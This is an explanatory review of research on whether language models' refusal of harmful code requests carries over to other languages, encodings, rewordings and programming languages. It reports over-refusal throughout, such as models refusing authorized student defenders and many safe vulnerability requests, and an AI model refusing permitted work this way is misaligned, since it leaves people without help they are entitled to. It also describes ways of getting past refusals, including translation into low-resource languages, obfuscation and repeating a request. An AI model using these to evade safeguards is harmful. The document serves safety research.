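# Does refusal of harmful code requests generalize across languages and obfuscations?

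## How models learn to refuse and what carrying over would mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies offer these models as assistants that answer questions and write software, and train them to refuse some requests, which means declining to do what is asked. Developers want their models to refuse harmful code requests, which ask for working software meant to cause harm, such as a program that locks a stranger's files and demands a ransom.

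Developers teach models to refuse through examples, most of them in English and plainly worded. But users can make the same request in Swahili, in symbols that stand for English letters, in different words, or by asking for code in a rarely used programming language. If refusal depends on phrasing, it stops only the people who phrase their requests as expected. Unfamiliar phrasing can also lead a model to refuse a harmless request.

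### From raw text to refusal

A model learns language and code in pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. It learns which requests to refuse in a later stage called safety training, because predicting text does not by itself teach it to refuse any.

The Allen Institute for AI published the data behind every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so the proportions are on record for at least one family. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. For the version meant for ordinary chat, three much shorter stages follow:

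- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good answers to sample requests. Olmo 3 used 2,152,112 of these, and 110,295 of them, about 5%, came from three collections devoted to safety.
- In preference training, developers supply a better and a worse answer to each request and adjust the model so that the better one becomes more likely. Safety requests made up about 10% of the 259,922 used here. For a harmful request the better answer is normally a refusal, as it always is in the 12-language training set that Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built.
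- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a score rewards the good ones, in this case on chat, mathematics and code.

The larger chat model averaged 92.1 on safety tests after the supervised stage, 88.9 after preference training and 89.5 at the end of training. It seems to have learned most of its refusal behavior by the end of the supervised stage.

A hundred thousand requests is a small sample of everything a model should decline, and adding more can lower performance on other tasks. When the same team added safety examples to a base mix for Olmo 2, the previous generation, the average benchmark score fell from 29.0 to 27.0 and one coding score fell from 23.2 to 14.0. The Olmo 3 mix is narrow in other ways too. About two thirds of its supervised coding requests come from collections of Python problems, and the only collection in the multilingual category supplies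 less than 5% of the total.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse using supervised examples, examples with written reasoning about the safety decision, and preference pairs. They found that the training method, and not only the data, changed how a model computes a refusal internally.

Pretraining text also skews toward English, more than the web itself does. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, is about 43% English. Developers rarely publish the language mix of their own data, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it by having each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and counting the languages. English made up 92% of the output from Meta's Llama 3.1, 75% from Google's Gemma 3 and 73% from Alibaba's Qwen 3. Russian makes up almost 10%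 of Common Crawl but only 0.4% to 1.3% of the three models' output. The method assumes that a model's output follows the proportions of its training data. This assumption held up reasonably well for Llama 2, whose language mix Meta published, with a correlation of about 0.8 between the estimated and actual rankings of languages.

Researchers sort languages into tiers by the amount of text available for training. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. By this definition, Russian and Polish are high-resource, Arabic and Hindi are medium-resource, and Swahili and Yoruba are low-resource, even though the last two each have tens of millions of speakers. Krasnodębska and colleagues,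 however, classify Polish as low-resource, so "low-resource" results from two studies may describe quite different sets of languages.

Safety datasets are also mostly in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 were in English only. Models have therefore probably been trained on little text in low-resource languages, and on even less that shows a refusal.

### The same request in another form

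Refusal generalizes, as the term is used here, if a model makes the same decision on semantically equivalent requests, which ask for the same thing in different surface forms. Surface form is everything about a request apart from its meaning, including its words, language, script, encoding and code style.

A harmless request such as "Write a Python script that renames my holiday photos by date" can be changed in several ways. Translating it into Swahili changes the human language. Encoding it keeps every letter but writes it in other symbols, as braille does for print. Asking for the script in Fortran changes the programming language, which hardly alters the request but requires the model to produce something quite different. The request can also be reworded in the same language, as in "My holiday pictures have useless file names. Could a small program put the date in them?" Encodings and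 deliberately roundabout rewrites are kinds of obfuscation, which means rewriting text or code so that it keeps its meaning but its surface form becomes hard to recognize.

Some changes make it easier than others to establish that two requests are equivalent. A reader can check an encoding by reversing it symbol by symbol. Two programs are equivalent if they behave alike, which a programmer can at least partly test. Translations and rewrites match the original less exactly, and if the meaning or tone also changes, the test no longer isolates the effect of form.

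*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. But the English requests were blunt and the others were framed differently, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from language and how much from framing. With only 14 requests per language, a single different answer moves the rate by seven points. The scoring also searched for English refusal phrases, so it could have counted a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. The drop may well be real, but these results don't establish its size.

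Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used tighter controls across 60 languages in *How I Aligned Your Model*. Separate models checked that the translations kept the harmful meaning, and many of the harmful requests were paired with a harmless request that had the same sentence frame.

### Refusal rate and over-refusal

Those twins are included because a refusal rate, the share of requests in a test set that a model refuses, means little if it is measured only on harmful requests. A model may also over-refuse, which means refusing legitimate requests. For instance, programmers speak of "killing" a program when they stop it, and a model that reacts to the verb may decline to help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) cites earlier work that used 250 hand-written safe requests and identified this overreaction to particular words as a main cause of over-refusal.

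The table gives invented results for one model that receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each form.

| Form of the request | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| Form A | 88 | 7 | 81 |
| Form B | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Form C | 96 | 93 | 3 |
| Form D | 45 | 41 | 4 |

The refusal has carried over only in Form A. The model refuses harmful requests most often in Form C, more often even than in plain English, but it refuses nearly everything else in that form too, so its decisions have almost nothing to do with harm. Forms B and D have similar values in the first column but very different ones in the second. In Form B the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, though too weakly, while in Form D it does no better than chance.

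Aziz and colleagues report the last column, harmful refusals minus harmless ones, as selectivity. Faruna instead defines the loss of refusal as 1 − *R*<sub>L</sub>/*R*<sub>EN</sub>, where *R*<sub>L</sub> is the refusal rate for harmful requests in the other language and *R*<sub>EN</sub> is the rate in English. A model that refused every request in every language would have a loss of zero, and with no harmless requests in the test, the results wouldn't show that it refused those too.

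Real models show both problems. Aziz and colleagues tested three fairly small open models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They also refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so the pattern matches Form B. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B tends toward the opposite problem. Neuwinger and colleagues found that it gave unsafe answers to about 0.5% of translated harmful requests, but refused 31.8% of the harmless twins in one test set and 45.1% in another. These two refusal rates are probably too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. Even so, Google's Gemma 4 refused far fewer of the same twins (3.2% and 7.5%), though it gave a few more unsafe answers.

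A model's behavior in other languages also can't be inferred from its English results. An Olmo 3.1 model, from the family described above, gave no unsafe answers to the 200 English requests in one of these test sets but gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translations. Llama 3.3's rate of unsafe answers fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. By the definition used here, neither model's decisions carried over fully, though only Olmo's changed for the worse. On the other test set, Olmo's rate rose from 2.8% to 10.7%. The English figure there may be artificially low because Neuwinger and colleagues took the requests from WildGuardMix, one of the three safety collections in Olmo's training, so Olmo may have trained on some of the same sentences.

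A model can have the same refusal rate in two languages but refuse different requests in each. Suppose it refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests in English and 90 of the same requests in Hindi, but the ten it complies with in English are all different from the ten in Hindi. Its decision changed on 20 requests, which only a request-by-request comparison would show.

### Understanding, recognizing and acting

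When a model fails to refuse a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, the trouble may lie in any of three places.

A model may fail to understand the request. Results on harmless tasks give some idea of how common this is. Takase and Honda report that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved 78.8% of a set of school mathematics problems in English and 54.8% of the same problems in Swahili. Misunderstanding does not explain all of such a gap. A Qwen 3 model's score on Japanese problems rose from 77.6% to 87.2% when the worked examples had their answers in English, so part of the difficulty was working through the problem in Japanese rather than reading it. In safety tests, a model that misunderstands tends to produce an answer that is neither a refusal nor useful to the person asking. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels such answers "deflected" and counts them neither as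 safe behavior nor as harm.

The model may interpret the request correctly but fail to detect that it is harmful. In that case, its internal activity doesn't distinguish the request from an ordinary one.

A model may also fail to refuse even though its internal activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues point out that this looks the same from outside as a failure to recognize harm, since both end in a compliant answer. Researchers can tell the two apart by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, for example along a "harmfulness direction" on which harmful and harmless requests differ on average. The distinction matters for choosing a fix, since a model that cannot process a language probably needs more text in that language, while one that already separates harmful requests from harmless ones may need only a change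 in how it responds to them.

### Malware and accidental bugs

Research on "code security" includes both refusal tests and vulnerability tests. A refusal test asks the model for malicious software and records whether it declines. A vulnerability test makes a harmless request, such as for a web page with a login form, and checks the resulting code for mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Refusing the harmless request would be an error. Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen collections of malicious-code requests in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, and they criticize the literature for routinely conflating the two kinds of test. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, so a high score for secure code is not evidence that the model refuses to write malware. Refusal tests also differ from one another, since some mix requests for working malicious code with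 questions about how such code works.

### Four views of the gap

Researchers differ on why refusal fails to carry over and what would help. Some think safety training ties refusal to the wording of its mostly English examples, so refusal weakens as requests differ more from those examples. Others think a model still detects harm in an unfamiliar form, but too weakly or at the wrong level to trigger a refusal. A third group attributes the failure to narrow training and expects examples in more languages and forms, together with explicit reasoning about each request, to fix it. A fourth explanation is specific to code. Many programs are dual-use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, so a model could understand exactly what a program does and still be unable to tell from that alone whether to refuse to write it.

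## The view that refusal is tied to familiar wording

Pretraining covers far more languages, programming languages and styles than safety training does, so a model can learn to do useful work in languages and styles for which its training included hardly any refusals. Since 2023, researchers have used the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where a model's capabilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training doesn't cover.

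A model may be able to write a working Python script from a request in Swahili without being taught that combination, because its pretraining covered both. Refusal is trained later and may not generalize as far. More pretraining might not help, since it could extend the model's capability to more forms of request while the safety examples stayed the same. More varied safety examples should help, a prediction that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested with their 12-language training set.

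Early support for this view came from Yong and colleagues and from Deng and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models were much more likely to comply with harmful requests translated into low-resource languages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) recount these findings in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies.

In the narrow version of this view, the keyword account, particular words trigger a refusal. In the broad version, the resemblance account, refusal depends on how similar the whole request is to those in the safety training. Both accounts predict that models will answer harmful requests that look unfamiliar and refuse harmless ones that look like the training examples.

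### How training could create the tie

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trained their own models to look for the second kind of error. They observed that a harmful training request usually has harmless parts. For example, a request for help with a video of fake customer testimonials includes a polite opening and the ordinary task of making a video. When developers train a model to refuse the whole request, it may learn to refuse the harmless parts too.

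To test this, the team had another model remove the harmful content from the training requests and keep the rest. They then gave safety training to a version of Llama 3 that seldom refused anything. Its refusal rate on the harmless versions rose from 3.6% to 71.4%, even though the training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers.

Xue and colleagues also rewrote the remaining requests in three steps. Rewording them while keeping the same content barely changed the refusal rate, which went to 70.6%. Removing one detail lowered it to 64.3%, and removing several lowered it to 45.4%. They interpret this as refusal becoming less likely as requests differ more from those in training. But nearly all of the drop came from removing content, so the experiment supports the resemblance account much better than the keyword account.

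The effect also appeared in code. When the harmless part of the training mix was a generic set of about 22,000 requests, the model refused 99.1% of the requests in a test of SQL, the standard language for querying databases. With 248 harmless requests built from the leftovers instead, it refused only 5.4%, though it also complied with somewhat more harmful requests. Xue and colleagues suggest that the SQL refusals occurred because commands such as "drop" and "execute" sound dangerous outside databases. This can't be the main reason, because the model trained on the generic set was far too ready to refuse requests in general, including 95.8% of school mathematics problems.

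However, a single word can make models refuse more often. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They added one harm-related word, unrelated to the request, to each of 130 prompts that all eight models had answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. One of the models refused more often even on prompts where, in a separate chat, it could reliably identify the added word as a mistake.

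An added word may also change what a request appears to ask for. When the researchers appended such words to harmless prompts, the model treated the word as part of the request in 98.6% of the refusals. Swapping in a synonym is a better test because it changes the meaning less. In harmless prompts that a model had refused, replacing one important word with a synonym that had no harmful associations lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so editing alone doesn't explain the drop.

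This is the best evidence for the keyword account, but it supports only a modest version because many refusals remained even after the most effective synonym swaps. Language models, not people, checked that the synonyms kept the meaning, and all the prompts were in English. Zhang and colleagues also say they have not shown that safety training causes the sensitivity.

### Refusal in other languages

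Faruna proposes a geometric version of the wording view, called "refusal centroid drift", to explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash refused far fewer harmful requests in four West African languages than in English on Faruna's benchmark, LSR. Under this hypothesis, safety training builds an internal representation of what to refuse around sequences of English tokens, and requests in languages with little training text produce activations too far from that representation to trigger a refusal.

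If this hypothesis is right, the drop should be larger for languages with less training text, appear across all kinds of harm, persist when requests use local cultural framing, and recur when the test is repeated. Faruna reports support for all four predictions, but 14 requests per language are too few to test most of them. The highest and lowest refusal rates among the four languages differ by only about three requests, which is too few to rank the languages. The requests also cover four kinds of harm, so each language has only three or four requests of each kind. The West African requests had no plain versions for comparison, which are needed to test the prediction about cultural framing.

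The measure is also simpler than its name suggests, because Faruna calculated drift from refusal rates and did not examine activations. The largest published value, 0.55 for Igala, is the English refusal rate of 90% minus the Igala rate of 35%. The paper's formula, which uses the ratio of the two rates, would give 0.61.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, examined activations. They took harmful requests from an existing English test set and prepared two versions in each of four African languages (Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili). One was a machine translation corrected by native speakers, and the other used more local expressions. They gave these to versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

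At a middle layer of each model, the team averaged the activations for harmful English requests and subtracted the average for safe English text. The result, *r*<sub>EN</sub>, is an arrow that points from safe to harmful. They calculated a second arrow, *r*<sub>L</sub>, in the same way for each African language, and then measured how much of the English arrow it reproduced:

retained share = (*r*<sub>EN</sub> · *r*<sub>L</sub>) / (*r*<sub>EN</sub> · *r*<sub>EN</sub>) × 100%

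The dot product in the numerator grows with how far the second arrow extends in the direction of the first. If the two arrows are identical, the share is 100%. For the direct translations, the share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, and negative in six of those. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. The results for the local versions were similar.

The models' internal distinction between safe and harmful English text mostly failed to reappear in the other languages, as the wording view predicts. But the models may still have distinguished harmful from safe requests in those languages in a different way. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two dimensions, that the English arrow is (10, 0) and the arrow for another language is (1, 8). The retained share is only 10%, but harmful and safe requests in the other language are still about 8 units apart,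 almost entirely along the second dimension.

The arrows may also reflect something besides harm. The safe text came from a different dataset for each of several languages, including a collection of translated sentences for Twi. Part of each arrow could therefore be the difference between a question and some other kind of text. The same problem affects another finding, that the direct and local versions are nearly identical inside the model (with similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means the same direction). Both arrows start from the same average of safe text, so if that average is far from the harmful requests for any reason, the two arrows will point almost the same way.

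The internal measure didn't track behavior closely either. The team estimated how likely the models were to begin an answer with a standard refusal phrase, and this probability averaged about 1% across the African-language requests. Hausa had the highest probability, nearly 4%, although its retained share was close to zero or negative in every model. The results don't include English for comparison, and the measure wouldn't count a refusal in unusual words.

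The models were often confused. Native speakers who read the outputs found repetition, corrupted Amharic script and answers in the wrong language. The main text presents one Swahili answer from Mistral as a case where the model clearly understood a harmful request and complied, but the note beside that answer describes failed or limited understanding. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and don't claim to have found the cause.

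*MPO* (2025) found similar evidence using a measure that doesn't depend on comparing directions with English. It translated 100 safety-related questions and measured how strongly three models favored a safe answer over an unsafe one. The preference was weaker in lower-resource languages.

None of these studies can separate the effect of safety training from that of pretraining. Most of the work that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed attributes weak refusal to uneven pretraining, which leaves a model with poor representations of some languages. Those languages also have the fewest safety examples, so either cause would make refusal rates fall as a language's resources fall.

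*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four models with copies that had lost their refusal behavior, using harmless requests that sound sensitive. Another model judged which answer was more helpful. In most of the five non-English languages, safety training reduced helpfulness more than it did in English, and in many cases it also gave weaker protection against harmful requests. On two of the three test sets, outright refusals explained little of the lost helpfulness. The safety-trained models mostly answered, but with less useful detail. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the wording view, because if safety training just faded outside English, it should also get in the way less often there.

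### Defenders who use attackers' words

People who fight malware use much of the same vocabulary as people who write it. If models refuse requests because they resemble harmful ones, they should often refuse defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students' work was authorized, so the study counts every refusal as an over-refusal. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

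Requests that contained at least one of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", had a refusal rate of 30.5%, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Campbell and colleagues sorted different requests with a word search and did not write matched pairs, so the two groups also differ in what the students wanted done, although the paper calls them semantically equivalent. Refusal rates varied at least as much by task, from zero for log analysis to 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening, which means changing settings to make a system more secure. A student analyzing malware is more likely to write "payload" than one reading a log file, so the comparison doesn't show whether the word or the task led to the refusals.

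The paper presents a rewriting experiment as causal evidence about keywords, but the instructions were to remove students' statements that they had permission and keep the attack vocabulary. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that claiming authorization can make refusal more likely, but it is not evidence about the eleven words. Some of the fall may also be chance, because a model's answers vary and repeating a refused request in the same wording sometimes works.

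By a rough count from the published rates, at most about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one of the words, and those requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The other 250 or so refusals must have had another cause.

Campbell and colleagues also conclude that models respond to general similarity with harmful content more than to individual words. They tried to predict refusals and scored each predictor on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only attack words and claims of authorization scored 0.572. Another used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's overall content, and scored 0.827.

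The low score is weaker evidence than it looks because a word that appears in 5% of requests can't predict most refusals, however strong its effect when it does appear. The attack words alone could score only about 0.54 by the rough count above. The high score is also ambiguous, since embeddings reflect topic, task and style together. The data fit the resemblance account, but they would also fit models that refuse certain tasks regardless of wording.

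The refusal rates are probably too high. In a sample of 200 answers, the automatic search for refusal phrases flagged 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. The search also counted warnings about misuse as refusals. Models may add these warnings more often when a request contains attack vocabulary, which could have widened the gap between the two groups.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) came closer to proper matching, although in biology. Each of its 47 sets has three requests about the same protein-design task, at three levels of risk. The levels didn't differ significantly in length, and no technical term appeared at only one level, but the phrasing and the software mentioned varied within a set. This design keeps the form roughly constant and varies the risk. A test of the wording view also needs to keep the task and its purpose the same and change only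 the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues did this for general requests in their synonym experiment, but Campbell and colleagues did not do it for security.

Newer models still refuse some requests from defenders. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 software vulnerabilities, with requests that ranged from explaining a flaw to building a working attack. Of the seven models whose weights are not public, five refused every request the researchers classed as risky, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The safe and risky requests concerned the same vulnerable programs, so the models could have refused safe requests because they resembled risky ones. The results would look the same if companies had deliberately chosen to have their models refuse anything close to an attack.

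### What a falling refusal rate leaves open

Safety training can generalize beyond its original wording. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), researchers trained a model to respect limits on its permissions in simulated tasks where breaking them was profitable. On 24 new tasks, the trained model broke the limits less often, including when the same permission was worded differently. It also used extra permissions when it had them, so it had not merely become more cautious. Respecting a permission limit is different from refusing to write malware, but the result counts against the idea that safety training can teach only surface patterns.

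The main reply to the wording view is that a lower refusal rate, such as the one in LSR, doesn't show whether the model failed to understand the request, failed to recognize the harm, or recognized it but didn't refuse. Faruna tried to rule out the first possibility by writing the requests natively instead of translating them. This makes it more likely that the requests were good Yoruba or Hausa, but not that Gemini understood them, and LSR has no harmless tasks that would test whether it did.

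Even if wording were proven to affect refusal, the reason would still be unclear, because a change of language or vocabulary could weaken either the model's internal signal of harm or the link from that signal to refusal. Aziz and colleagues argue from the activations in their 23-language study that a weakened link is the more common failure in low-resource languages.

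## The view that models recognize harm but fail to act on it

A model that complies with a harmful request in Swahili may still process that request differently from a harmless one. If the difference is too weak, or at the wrong level, to trigger a refusal, then safety training has partly carried over, and a small adjustment might be enough to make the model refuse. Under the wording view, this would take many new training examples.

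### Measuring harmfulness inside a model

A language model processes text in dozens of successive stages called layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

They compute the harmfulness direction, *v*, much as Oppong and colleagues computed their arrows, by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, but they also scale the result to a length of 1:

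*v* = (*μ*<sub>H</sub> − *μ*<sub>N</sub>) / ‖*μ*<sub>H</sub> − *μ*<sub>N</sub>‖

Here *μ*<sub>H</sub> and *μ*<sub>N</sub> are the harmful and harmless averages, and the double bars stand for the distance between them. The harmfulness score of a request *x* is the projection of its activation *h*(*x*) onto this direction, or how far along the direction it lies:

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

Suppose, in an invented two-dimensional example, that the harmful average is (7, 5) and the harmless average is (4, 1). The difference is (3, 4), with length 5, so *v* is (0.6, 0.8). A new request with the activation (5, 5) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The harmful average scores 8.2 and the harmless average scores 3.2, so the new request looks more like the harmful group.

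Researchers measure how well the scores separate the two groups using the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every harmful request outscores every harmless one. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 5 from every score would leave it unchanged, even though this could greatly change the behavior of a system that reacts only to scores above a fixed level.

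### A signal that falls short of the threshold

The table gives invented harmfulness scores for eight requests in each of two languages.

| Language | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Low-resource | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |

The AUC is 1 in both languages. In the high-resource language, a threshold of 5.5 classifies all eight requests correctly. In the low-resource language, the same threshold flags only one of the four harmful requests.

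A threshold of 2.5 again separates the harmful low-resource requests from the harmless ones. Two labeled examples could be enough to find it, such as a harmful request that scores 4 and a harmless one that scores 1. But using 2.5 for both languages would work poorly, since it would flag two of the harmless high-resource requests.

Real scores overlap. If the highest-scoring harmless request in the low-resource language scored 3.5 instead of 2, it would outscore one of the harmful requests. The harmful request would then score higher in 15 of the 16 harmful-harmless pairs, giving an AUC of about 0.94. No threshold would sort every request correctly.

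Models don't contain an explicit threshold like this one. Researchers set a threshold when they turn the scores into a classifier. The example applies to refusal only if a model becomes likely to refuse once the score is high enough relative to scores in the languages it learned to refuse in.

### The evidence from 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues looked for this pattern in three open models from 2024: Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). They machine-translated 572 harmful and 500 harmless English test requests into ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages. Refusal rates differed widely between the models, which the averages across them do not show.

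| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The team learned one harmfulness direction per model from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23 languages. The scores separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance even in the worst. In several combinations of model and language, the separation was good although the model refused few of the harmful requests. Harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores on average in all three models, as in the invented example.

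The direction also influences behavior. When the researchers added it to a model's activations, the model refused more harmful requests. Low-resource languages needed a larger addition than high-resource ones to reach the highest refusal rate, as one would expect if their scores start lower. The model never refused some requests, however much of the direction the researchers added.

The AUC depends only on the labels of the requests, but the refusal rates depend on an automatic judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Human readers checked 600 answers in the low-resource languages, and their labels matched the judge's on 92.5% of them. In 32 of the 45 mismatches, the judge labeled the answer a refusal and the reader did not. Overall, the judge labeled 146 answers as refusals and the readers labeled 127, so the true refusal rates in these languages are probably a few points lower than published.

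The choice of judge matters more for medium-resource languages. Another judge, PolyGuard, covers four of the seven, and using it raised Llama's average refusal rate for harmful requests in those four by 23.5 points. Llama's rate in high-resource languages rose by only 11.9 points, so the gap between the two groups shrank from about 16 points to 5. The human check didn't include medium-resource languages, so it's unclear which judge was right. The evidence for a drop in low-resource languages is stronger. Using a third judge, Qwen3Guard, which covers four of the six, changed each model's average refusal rate for harmful requests in those four by less than 4 points, although it raised Qwen's refusal rate for harmless requests by 12 points.

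### Recalibrating with a few examples

If low-resource scores have only shifted, a few examples should be enough to correct them. Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, using ten related directions instead of one, and then adjusted it with examples from the target language. In a simpler test with the single direction, one or two examples of each kind often improved classification. With so few examples, adjusting the existing direction usually worked better than learning a new one.

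They then used the classifier to push the model's activations toward refusal when it labels a request harmful and away from refusal when it labels the request harmless. The model's weights stay the same. The table shows the effect on selectivity (the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones).

| Model | High-resource, original model | Low-resource, original model | Low-resource, classifier trained on high-resource data only | Low-resource, with 32 more examples of each kind |
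|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 92.8 | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 84.7 | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |

With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones on average. Their scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed. The improvement in refusals is large for so little data, and it would be hard to explain if the models carried no information about harm in these languages.

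But the repair closed only about 60% of the gap between low- and high-resource languages for Gemma, 40% for Qwen and a quarter for Llama. The repaired Llama was also less selective than the original when the classifier had no examples from the target language.

The causes of the remaining failures differ by model. For Gemma, the classifier had mislabeled 94% of the harmful requests that still got no refusal, so a better classifier would fix most of them. For Qwen, it had mislabeled only 32%. It had correctly flagged the other 68%, and the method had pushed Qwen toward refusal, but Qwen still did not refuse. Llama's failures were split almost evenly between these two causes. The threshold example therefore describes Gemma much better than Qwen, whose failures seem to come largely from a later step between the harmfulness score and the answer.

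The results don't depend entirely on machine translation. The team also tried the method on IndoSafety, a set of requests that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. The original models refused 6% to 16% of the harmful requests, and with the method they refused 60% to 89%. Pushing toward refusal on every request, without a classifier, raised these rates by another 2 to 4 points. This test of behavior used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the push spares harmless ones.

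### Whether languages share a direction

A direction learned in some languages can be useful in others only if the languages share it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim that they do, in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They computed a separate direction for each of 14 languages in almost the same way as above, except that they left out harmful requests the model leaned toward answering. Following earlier work on English, they called each one a "refusal direction".

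The team compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the layer where they measured refusal, the directions for different languages were nearly parallel. The team concluded that models encode refusal in much the same way in every language where they refuse reliably.

The claim covers only "safety-aligned" languages, where refusal already works, so it cannot by itself explain why refusal fails in other languages. In Yoruba, the exception in this study, the three main models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests. Adding the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance rate in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%, but lowered it to zero in most other languages.

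The team attributed the failures to weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. The score is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. For Llama 3.1, it was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese. Harmful requests that the models answered tended to lie between the two groups.

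This explanation fits English better than the other languages. Llama's silhouette score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Aziz and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to a compact group of harmful requests that still lies too near the harmless ones. They regard weak separation as an incomplete explanation, and their AUC results, which measure separation only along the harmfulness direction, support this view.

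Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the analysis in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and 92.0% in Tajik. The groups of harmful and harmless requests were also less separated than in English, where the silhouette score was 0.36, compared with 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.07 in Bashkir and Tajik.

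Only the Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one. The Bashkir direction was perpendicular to the English one at the layer where English refusal was clearest, but came closer to it in later layers. The Tajik direction came closer in earlier layers. A test at a single layer could therefore miss a signal in other layers.

Ivanova tested the directions causally by removing them. Removing a direction from Belarusian or from a language with reliable refusal also affected refusal in other languages, but Ivanova found no reliable effect from removing the Bashkir or Tajik directions. Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian. It helped only partly in Bashkir, where compliance fell from 88% to 41%, and in Tajik, where it fell from 92% to 43%. These tests covered only harmful requests, so some of the new refusals may have come from a general tendency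 to refuse more.

Ivanova used one model and machine translations, which she checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. She was least confident about the Bashkir translations, so translation errors could account for some of the difference there. Still, the results suggest that languages share a direction to varying degrees, and least where refusal is weakest.

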